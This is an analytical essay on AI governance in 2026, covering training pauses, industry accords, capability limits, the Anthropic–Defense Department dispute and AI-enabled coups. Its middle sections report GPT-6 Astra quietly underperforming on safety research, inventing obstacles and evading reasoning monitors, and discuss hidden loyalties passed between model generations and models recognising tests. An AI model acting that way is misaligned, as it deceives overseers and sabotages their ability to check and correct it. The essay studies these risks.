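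OpenAI could recognise the problem quickly because its safety case, an evidence-based argument that a project is safe enough to continue, stated the assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. When OpenAI resumed training, it cut off internet access altogether. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service its models could still reach.

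Anthropic didn't join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The two companies ended up with similar restrictions, but each acted after its own incidents, so the similarity is weak evidence of a norm between them.

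### The White House accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. In December, the companies agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

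Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They seem to have no legal force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing giving his new AI task force a role in enforcing them. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, said the government wouldn't just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

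A larger weakness is that a company with weak controls could pass its audit. The auditors' task is to check whether each company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and weak controls can meet that test. The minimum standards due in January might fix this if they are demanding enough.

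Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use.

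Apollo's six-person team will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. This arrangement is a much better check than a company's report on itself.

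### Why a norm needs a measurable threshold

Companies that hold back only if their rivals do too need a way to tell whether their rivals are doing so. Suppose two companies promise not to release anything "too dangerous", and each releases four models a year. If every harmless release has a 10 per cent chance of looking like a violation to the other company, there is a 57 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Either company might then abandon the promise, believing the other already had.

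Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has crossed its own line. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought this meant that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone else could call the same acceleration large but not dramatic. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed some key evidence from the published report.

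In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They mentioned the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common rules, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had already raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reported at the time. The 2026 proposal added a possible way to measure that limit, by comparison with human abilities.

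That measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token. A recent model that began solving important open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

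Pachocki expects further surprising abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have made a specific improvement in monitoring. The improvement could be a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He hasn't proposed an exact limit or a date.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he objected that loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

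| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, but Kaplan argues that a limit would make it worse. Companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods and make a larger jump once the limit rose.

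Kaplan also warned that loss is easy to game, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a company could leave most computer code out of the first stage of training and teach it later. The model would then look weak on a test of predicting code, even if it ended up programming as well as its rivals. Developers also test their models on different texts, and Microsoft's AI chief says their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

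Training compute would be easier to compare than loss, but it has become a poor guide to capability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California's frontier AI law uses to define a frontier model. Loss at least reflects efficiency improvements that a limit on compute would miss.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including scores for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, and a delay before developers use a new model to build the next one. Combined measures would be harder to game than loss alone, but they would also give each company more room to argue that it hadn't reached the limit. The companies would therefore need to agree in advance on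 how to combine them.

### Antitrust law and companies outside the agreement

When competitors agree to sell less or release products later, customers usually pay more, so such agreements are suspect under American antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one.

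The law applies mainly to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own faces much less legal risk. This may be why Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could adopt individually. But a norm depends on companies expecting restraint from one another, and they base those expectations largely on their rivals' public statements. If a court treated such statements as an agreement, companies might say less and trust one another less.

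In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step, because a loosely worded exemption could let companies delay cheap products as well as dangerous ones. Regulators could, for example, say that companies may share test results and agree on when to add safeguards, but may not discuss prices.

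Companies outside the group are a different problem. All six signatories of the White House accord are American. Kupor argues that slowing down wouldn't stop developers in other countries, and Z.ai is only months behind the leaders in cyber skills. Short pauses are still possible. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, so other American companies were better placed to take advantage of them than Z.ai was. But a limit that lasted until someone invented a better way to monitor AI might stay in place for years, and Chinese companies could catch up in that time, so it would work only if they joined. Z.ai showed in Seoul that a Chinese developer can sign the same promise as American ones, but it then failed to publish a policy on time, so a signature doesn't guarantee that a company will follow through.

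### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A dispute over military contracts tested whether one supplier could keep to a norm when the customer could buy from others. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026, the department demanded that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

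Anthropic refused to give way by the department's deadline of 27 February. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and that spring courts disagreed about whether to suspend the measures.

xAI had already accepted the department's terms. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's two limits, but within hours of Trump's order OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified systems. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, and OpenAI said that existing law and its own safeguards would rule out what Anthropic had objected to. After heavy criticism, it added more explicit wording about domestic surveillance a few days later.

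The department therefore lost a supplier without losing access to frontier AI. This is the unilateralist's curse applied to refusal. If each of four suppliers has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a request, the chance that at least one will accept is still 59 per cent. A company's refusal protects people only if nearly every capable competitor refuses too, or if the replacement is much worse.

Even so, the refusal probably had some effect on OpenAI. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and critics judged OpenAI's contract by whether it kept to those limits. The employees and critics were enforcing something like a norm, and OpenAI changed its wording in response. But better contract wording gives much less protection than a supplier that can't or won't provide the system.

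### Principle or commercial interest?

Amodei thinks good practices can spread through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can happen but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He adds that by competing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race.

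OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, and scaling policies spread after 2023. Both developments fit Amodei's account. But a company that copies a popular practice to attract staff is also following its commercial interest, so it may copy only the parts that job applicants notice. OpenAI, for example, gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised.

Tech Trenches takes a more cynical view of Anthropic's latest promises. On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. Its shares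 rose about 7 per cent that morning, although an index was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

The critic accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But protecting a valuable model from theft serves both business and safety, so the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if business and safety conflicted.

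The defence dispute is better evidence that a promise can change what a company does. Anthropic gave up a large customer and risked losing others, which it could have avoided by accepting the same terms as xAI. It also gained some business, since its Claude app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps the next day, but it could hardly have counted on that when it refused.

In the same week, however, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training even if its rivals continued. The difference may be that a company that gives up a contract loses one customer, while a long halt in training could lose it its place at the frontier. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, from February to June, and Amodei says the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. No leading company has yet held back a finished, profitable model for a year while a rival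 sold one just as good.

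## Seizing power with AI instead of human helpers

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, the department turned to other suppliers. People trying to seize a whole country have usually found refusal harder to get around, because they need many soldiers to hold the streets, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the ministries running. If AI could do this work, a leader might take power with very few willing followers.

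### Why soldiers join a coup

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, counts 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. Lawfare's review of the book notes that at least one attempt took place in 80 per cent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and in half of those in Asia.

According to War on the Rocks, Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which people do best by choosing what others choose. He disagrees with scholars who treat a coup as a small battle, which the stronger side wins, and with those who treat it as a violent election, which the more popular side wins. The naming experiments were also coordination games, but an officer who backs the losing side in a coup may go to prison or be shot.

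Suppose each officer values being on the winning side at 10 and the losing side at 0, and gets an extra 2 for backing the side they prefer. Let p be the probability that the coup succeeds.

- Officers who prefer the government get 10p on average from joining the coup and 10(1 − p) + 2 from opposing it. They join once p is above 60 per cent.
- Officers who prefer the plotters get 10p + 2 from joining and 10(1 − p) from opposing. They join once p is above 40 per cent.

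The officers' own preferences matter only between those two figures. If the plotters convince everyone that the coup has a 70 per cent chance, even officers who would rather it failed will join, and it will probably succeed. Plotters therefore try to bluff senior officers into thinking most of the army has already changed sides, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that he overstates the importance of controlling information. Turkey's attempted coup of 2016 failed even though the plotters took over broadcasting.

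Norms against coups work through the same expectations. In an established democracy, an officer who hears of a plot expects nearly all colleagues to stay loyal, so joining would be foolish even if the officer dislikes the government. But the norm could weaken quickly if officers began to doubt one another's loyalty. In a later Journal of Democracy article, Singh argued that coups weren't making a comeback, but that norms against them were starting to erode.

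### Three ways to need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. AI was well short of that when the report appeared in April 2025, but it has since come closer in some areas. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 Astra model reaches the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Robotics would have to advance much further before robots could replace an army.

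The report first warns about an AI workforce that is loyal to one leader. Such a workforce could arise before anyone planned a coup. A head of state can justify it by pointing out that he is the lawful commander of the armed forces, and a company executive can argue that extra constraints on AI staff would slow the work. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Nobody has to face the question until the head of state gives an unlawful order. Human soldiers would wonder what other soldiers were going to do, but the robots would follow their training, so the plotter would have no coordination problem to solve.

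AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to secretly give a leading company's model such a loyalty, because it would take a lot of technical work. The people who build AI are therefore a check on hidden loyalties, but this check weakens as AI takes over their work. If AI systems did all the research, there might be no people left to notice, and a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build. An army could then test a system thoroughly before buying it and still miss a loyalty that began several generations of models earlier.

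Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and their employees can use versions with few safeguards. Forethought expects companies to restrict employees' access as models become more dangerous, but chief executives and senior officials may demand exemptions, which could leave them with dangerous models that their staff can't use. Merging the leading developers into one government project would make this worse, because it would remove the outsiders best able to check what the project was doing.

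The advantage of exclusive access depends on how far behind everyone else is. In June, Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. A three-month lead is an advantage of about 19 per cent if some measure of capability doubles every year, but an eightfold advantage if it doubles every month.

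### Would a dictator still need engineers?

A talented general is useful in a war but is also well placed to overthrow a dictator, so dictators often choose loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a summary of an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky (2026) accepts that AI could ease this problem by monitoring officials or replacing them. One Chinese system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, who could resist because the state still needed them.

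Gunitsky and Schneier think that a ruler who replaced his human helpers with AI would come to depend on the engineers who maintain it. The ruler can't judge their technical work, and they could delay a warning or change what he sees. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne. Russia already treats its programmers carefully. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, the government subsidised their mortgages and let them defer military service. Most autocracies also have to rent their best AI from abroad, and a foreign supplier can cut them off suddenly, as happened in June when an American order led Anthropic to shut off its top models.

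AI's need for human engineers is a good reason to doubt that a dictator could soon manage without people, but engineers are a much weaker check than an army. If each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying and the plan needs all of them, five engineers will all comply 59 per cent of the time, while 500 soldiers almost never will. A ruler can also afford to pay five people extremely well. The engineers may also use their leverage to help a rival dictator, which does little for the public. Finally, the argument assumes that AI will keep needing human engineers, which is less likely if AI learns to do AI research by itself.

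### A 23 per cent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post from November that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a probability of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold, these routes contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability, and the risk if either assumption is false has to be estimated separately.

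Routes that include a head of government make up more than half of the 23 per cent. The author gives the most weight to two of them. In one, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic ones in AI, and in the other, a democratically elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the author thinks the company's own government could notice the threat and stop it. Anthropic's compliance with the June order supports this. An alliance between a company and a president is more dangerous partly because it removes that obstacle.

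The total depends heavily on judgement, because the author combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The author gives wide ranges, and small differences in the inputs can have large effects. A route with three steps has a 12.5 per cent chance of success if each step has a 50 per cent chance, but a 34 per cent chance if each step has a 70 per cent chance. Few people are in a position to check the numbers, since 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen who work on AI-driven concentration of power. The comparison between governments and companies is probably more reliable than the total, because others can examine the reason for it.

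### Giving more people the same tools

One response is to make sure that nobody has powerful AI alone. Forethought compares two risks. If a single actor holds a dangerous capability, the risk of a coup is very high, and if everyone holds it, terrorists and hostile states do too. For the most dangerous capabilities, the report favours sharing with a limited number of trusted groups that can watch one another. Who they should be depends on the capability:

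| Capability | Who should have access, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its development and use |
| Hacking | First those who secure critical systems, with several parties monitoring them, and later more people |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, and otherwise developers' staff and boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

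Project Glasswing followed roughly this order for hacking, although a company chose the defenders.

In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, Hadshar also supported giving several branches of government the best AI. A legislature with good AI could, for example, read every contract the executive signs and notice that one official was acquiring an unusual number of drones. But it would still need a court, an army or a large part of the public to act on what it found.

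Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several developers. Suppose each developer's systems have an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, the risk is 5 per cent. With three, it falls to at most 0.7 per cent if a plotter needs systems from any two suppliers, but rises to 14 per cent if systems from one are enough. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Several suppliers therefore help only if the remaining systems, or the people commanding them, are ready to step in. They also help less if they all used the same company's AI to design their products, because one hidden loyalty could then reach all of them.

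A determined leader could try to remove these protections first. Forethought answers that many people who would take power if it were easy won't spend years making it easy. Other powerful people also have a reason to resist, since they don't know who would end up in charge.

### Training models to refuse

The other main response is to have AI refuse to help with a power grab, as a soldier or an official might. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company's models should behave, takes this approach and treats AI as one of the "many hands" that such a grab needs.

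Unlike human helpers, copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply, which weakens the comparison between them. If there is a 10 per cent chance that training has made the model refuse, a plan that needs a hundred copies still goes ahead 90 per cent of the time. But a model that has learned the rule well may be more dependable than a frightened officer, because it has no family to threaten and can refuse without assurance that others will too. The protection therefore depends far more on how well the training works than on how many copies there are.

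A model also has to detect when a request is part of a coup plot, and each part may look innocent on its own. Lobbying is legal, for example, and looking for flaws in software is the first step in fixing them. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep records and look for patterns across many sessions, and wants AI systems to alert several independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

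In November 2026, OpenAI published some of the best evidence on how a model with ethical doubts behaves. Its staff had noticed in August that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, one researcher made no progress for days on a test of whether models sabotage their work, then made quick progress after switching to another model.

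OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented one version as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety version and 16 per cent for the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both.

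The gap shrank only from 6 percentage points to 5 when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused. It shrank to 0.75 points when OpenAI also left out every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but doesn't prove that they caused it. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of the sessions that first worried the staff contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the company's monitoring didn't flag the behaviour.

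In employees' everyday use, Astra openly refused 1.63 per cent of safety research requests. OpenAI identified a further kind of refusal in 0.25 per cent of requests, where the model's reasoning showed a decision to help less without telling the user. The true number of these covert cases may be much higher, because the model seldom wrote such decisions down.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, suggested a simpler explanation: the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse outright. It may have learned this behaviour in training. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and one of the automated graders gave somewhat higher scores for quiet underperformance than for either refusing or doing the whole task. OpenAI couldn't establish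 that the grader was the cause.

These results suggest that a model's scruples can change what it does, but that developers can't yet control how. Quiet foot-dragging might slow a plotter down, as a clerk might by losing an important file, but it warns nobody. If Singh is right that people in a coup watch what others do, an open refusal is much more useful, because everyone else can see that the plan is in trouble. Covert underperformance also hinders the people trying to prevent coups. To learn how to detect hidden loyalties, researchers have to build models that deceive, and a model might well consider that sketchy too. Astra was doing ordinary research, though, so its behaviour is only weak evidence of how it would respond to a real attempt to seize power.

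It is also getting harder to test in advance whether a model would help with a coup. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and that it is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A model could refuse to help with every simulated coup because it knows they are simulations, yet help with a real one.

### Who decides which orders are legitimate?

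A rule against helping with illegitimate power grabs requires someone to decide which ones are illegitimate. Forethought's simplest proposal is that AI should obey the law. That would stop AI from helping a general surround parliament with robots, but it wouldn't settle what AI should do in a constitutional crisis where the president and the courts each say the other is breaking the law. It also wouldn't stop a leader who removes checks on his power one legal step at a time. In a dictatorship, the same rule could lead AI to help the police against people campaigning for free elections.

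Letting the model judge for itself would give a lot of influence to whoever trained it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* criticises Anthropic on these grounds. The company and a nonprofit once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, but Anthropic alone decided what to do with their answers. Amodei has suggested that representative governments could contribute to the constitution, though not yet, because legislation is so slow. Slowness has some advantages for a rule against coups, since a leader shouldn't be able to change it quickly. Amodei has also said he would prefer joint oversight by several democratic governments, because a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

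Some of Forethought's proposals avoid the problem by leaving the judgement to people. A country could forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on its own citizens, for example, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. Or it could require several officials to approve any order to a large group of weapons and let a court veto it. A model can follow such rules without deciding who the rightful president is, and outsiders can tell more easily when someone has broken them. The rules would sometimes prevent a lawful government from acting quickly, but that seems acceptable if it preserves soldiers' ability to refuse.

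### If one developer leaves out the rule

In the defence dispute, one willing supplier was enough to undo the effect of Anthropic's refusal. The same could happen with a rule against power grabs, especially as users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. But seizing power differs from releasing a disease, because success depends on how strong everyone else is. A plotter whose AI is a year behind would face a government, a legislature and several companies with better systems. So leaving out the rule is most dangerous when the developer is well ahead of the others or when its customer already controls the army. Sharing capabilities and training models to refuse to help with power grabs are therefore more useful together than alone.

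Forethought wants governments to write such rules into law and into their contracts with AI companies, so that a customer can't choose the most obedient product. A contract gives each side some power to hold the other to the rule, but it protects nobody if the president and the company's chief executive agree to ignore it. Others, such as the legislature and outside auditors, would need to see the contract and be able to enforce it. An autocracy that builds its own models doesn't have to satisfy anyone else and can train the models to obey the ruler from the start.

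## Proposals to give everyone powerful AI

Some people who build AI want to go much further than Forethought and give a powerful system to everyone on Earth. They expect billions of well-equipped people to be harder to dominate than a few institutions.

### OpenAI's aim since 2015

OpenAI began with this idea. Its founders wrote in December 2015 that AI should extend individual human wills and be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*). The version now on the company's website, OpenAI (2015), lacks the word "safely". Sam Altman, then a co-chair, said he wanted AI to empower individuals, not to be "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human" (quoted in Elektor, *OpenAI*).

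The argument depends on the assumptions that people who have AI can stop anyone who tries to dominate them, and that wide distribution won't give too many people the means to cause a catastrophe. The founders presumably added "safely" because of the risk of catastrophe.

In 2015, OpenAI proposed to distribute AI technology itself, so it encouraged its researchers to publish their code and promised to share any patents. In its 2018 charter, it instead promised "broadly distributed benefits", which people can receive without having any AI, for example through cheaper medicine. It also expected safety concerns to reduce what it published.

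By 2026 OpenAI was promising everyone access to powerful AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that power should be decentralised among people and that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set the goal of giving everyone "a personal AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

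Neither statement presents distribution as sufficient. Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development, and Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He doesn't say who would decide that such a period had begun.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a fuller case in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), a newspaper article of 28 July, and expanded it two weeks later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people disagree about what makes a good life. But people with competing interests, he adds, keep one another in check. He concludes that the safest course is to give everyone an agent that pursues that person's own goals, and to have several companies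 at the frontier.

He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person could win in court with a weak case. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, the owners of computer systems would use them to fix security flaws.

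The example leaves out the possibility that the landlord has a better AI lawyer than the tenant, which could happen under Zuckerberg's own plan. Meta would offer a free version and auction extra computing power. He says the auction would direct the extra computing to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but people can bid only what they can afford. If the landlord bids $1,000 for more legal research and the tenant can afford only $20, the landlord gets it, even if the tenant is about to lose their home.

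Zuckerberg expects the police and armed forces to be able to deal with crime because they would have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He would also have companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that it could secure critical systems before the public release. But this would give officials early access to the most powerful AI, which is one of the ways Forethought fears a coup could happen. His proposed private mode, in which even Meta couldn't read what users write, would protect dissidents from surveillance but would also hide someone planning an attack.

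Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use them, companies will have solved the problem of aligning AI with its users. But people can trust and adopt a product that doesn't deserve their trust. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag most of the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra quietly did poor work, and an ordinary user would have been less likely to notice. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Zuckerberg's August essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company.

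His most important concession is that self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power, and so could outweigh everyone else combined while running on a small fraction of the world's computing. He proposes that companies like Meta build enough capacity to keep up with self-improvement while leaving people in charge of most of it. But controlling most of the chips wouldn't be enough. If 5 per cent of them ran a system 100 times as effective as the rest, it would outweigh the other 95 per cent by about five to one. People would regain the advantage only if they received the improvement too, or if rival systems of similar strength held one another back.

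Meta would profit from being the distributor. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the blogger Jeremy Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when governments could also require audits, impose liability or fund public research. This is a fair criticism of Zuckerberg's remedy, but it doesn't weaken his warning about concentrated control.

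### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees that power should be spread but thinks it matters which technologies are spread. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or the rise of a protector who then stays in charge. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) therefore wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without relying on a central authority. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

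His case has three main premises. The first is that free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. The second is that central authorities are often dangerous themselves, and he points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. The third is that a general halt to technology can't last, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Waste water monitoring detects new diseases early, and pocket devices test the air for the virus. Hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. Air filters have already reduced transmission, and the outbreak ends after about 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive.

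A norm of this kind can work even if many people ignore it. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others. If 60 per cent of people reliably avoid infection, each infected person infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. A norm against releasing a virus, however, can fail if a single person breaks it, because that person can start an outbreak. Defensive technology therefore reduces how much a society has to rely on everyone's restraint.

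The objection Buterin takes most seriously is that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has built these defences. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so the three bodies couldn't favour a particular country or company.

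Each body could still stop the world's largest AI systems by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a crisis, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 27 per cent. That risk may be worth accepting for the ability to stop the systems, since people can restart them, but Buterin's decentralised world would still depend on a few central institutions in an emergency.

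### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5 per cent in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. The gap of 12.1 percentage points was up from the 9.8 that an earlier Microsoft report (2026) gave for the first half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, at 70.1 per cent, while the United States had 31.3 per cent.

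Free chatbots alone can't close the gap in AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity or an internet connection. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, also use AI less than their incomes and internet access would predict.

Microsoft's figures are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), they cover only selected websites and apps, leave out AI built into other software, and are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also count someone who asked one question the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

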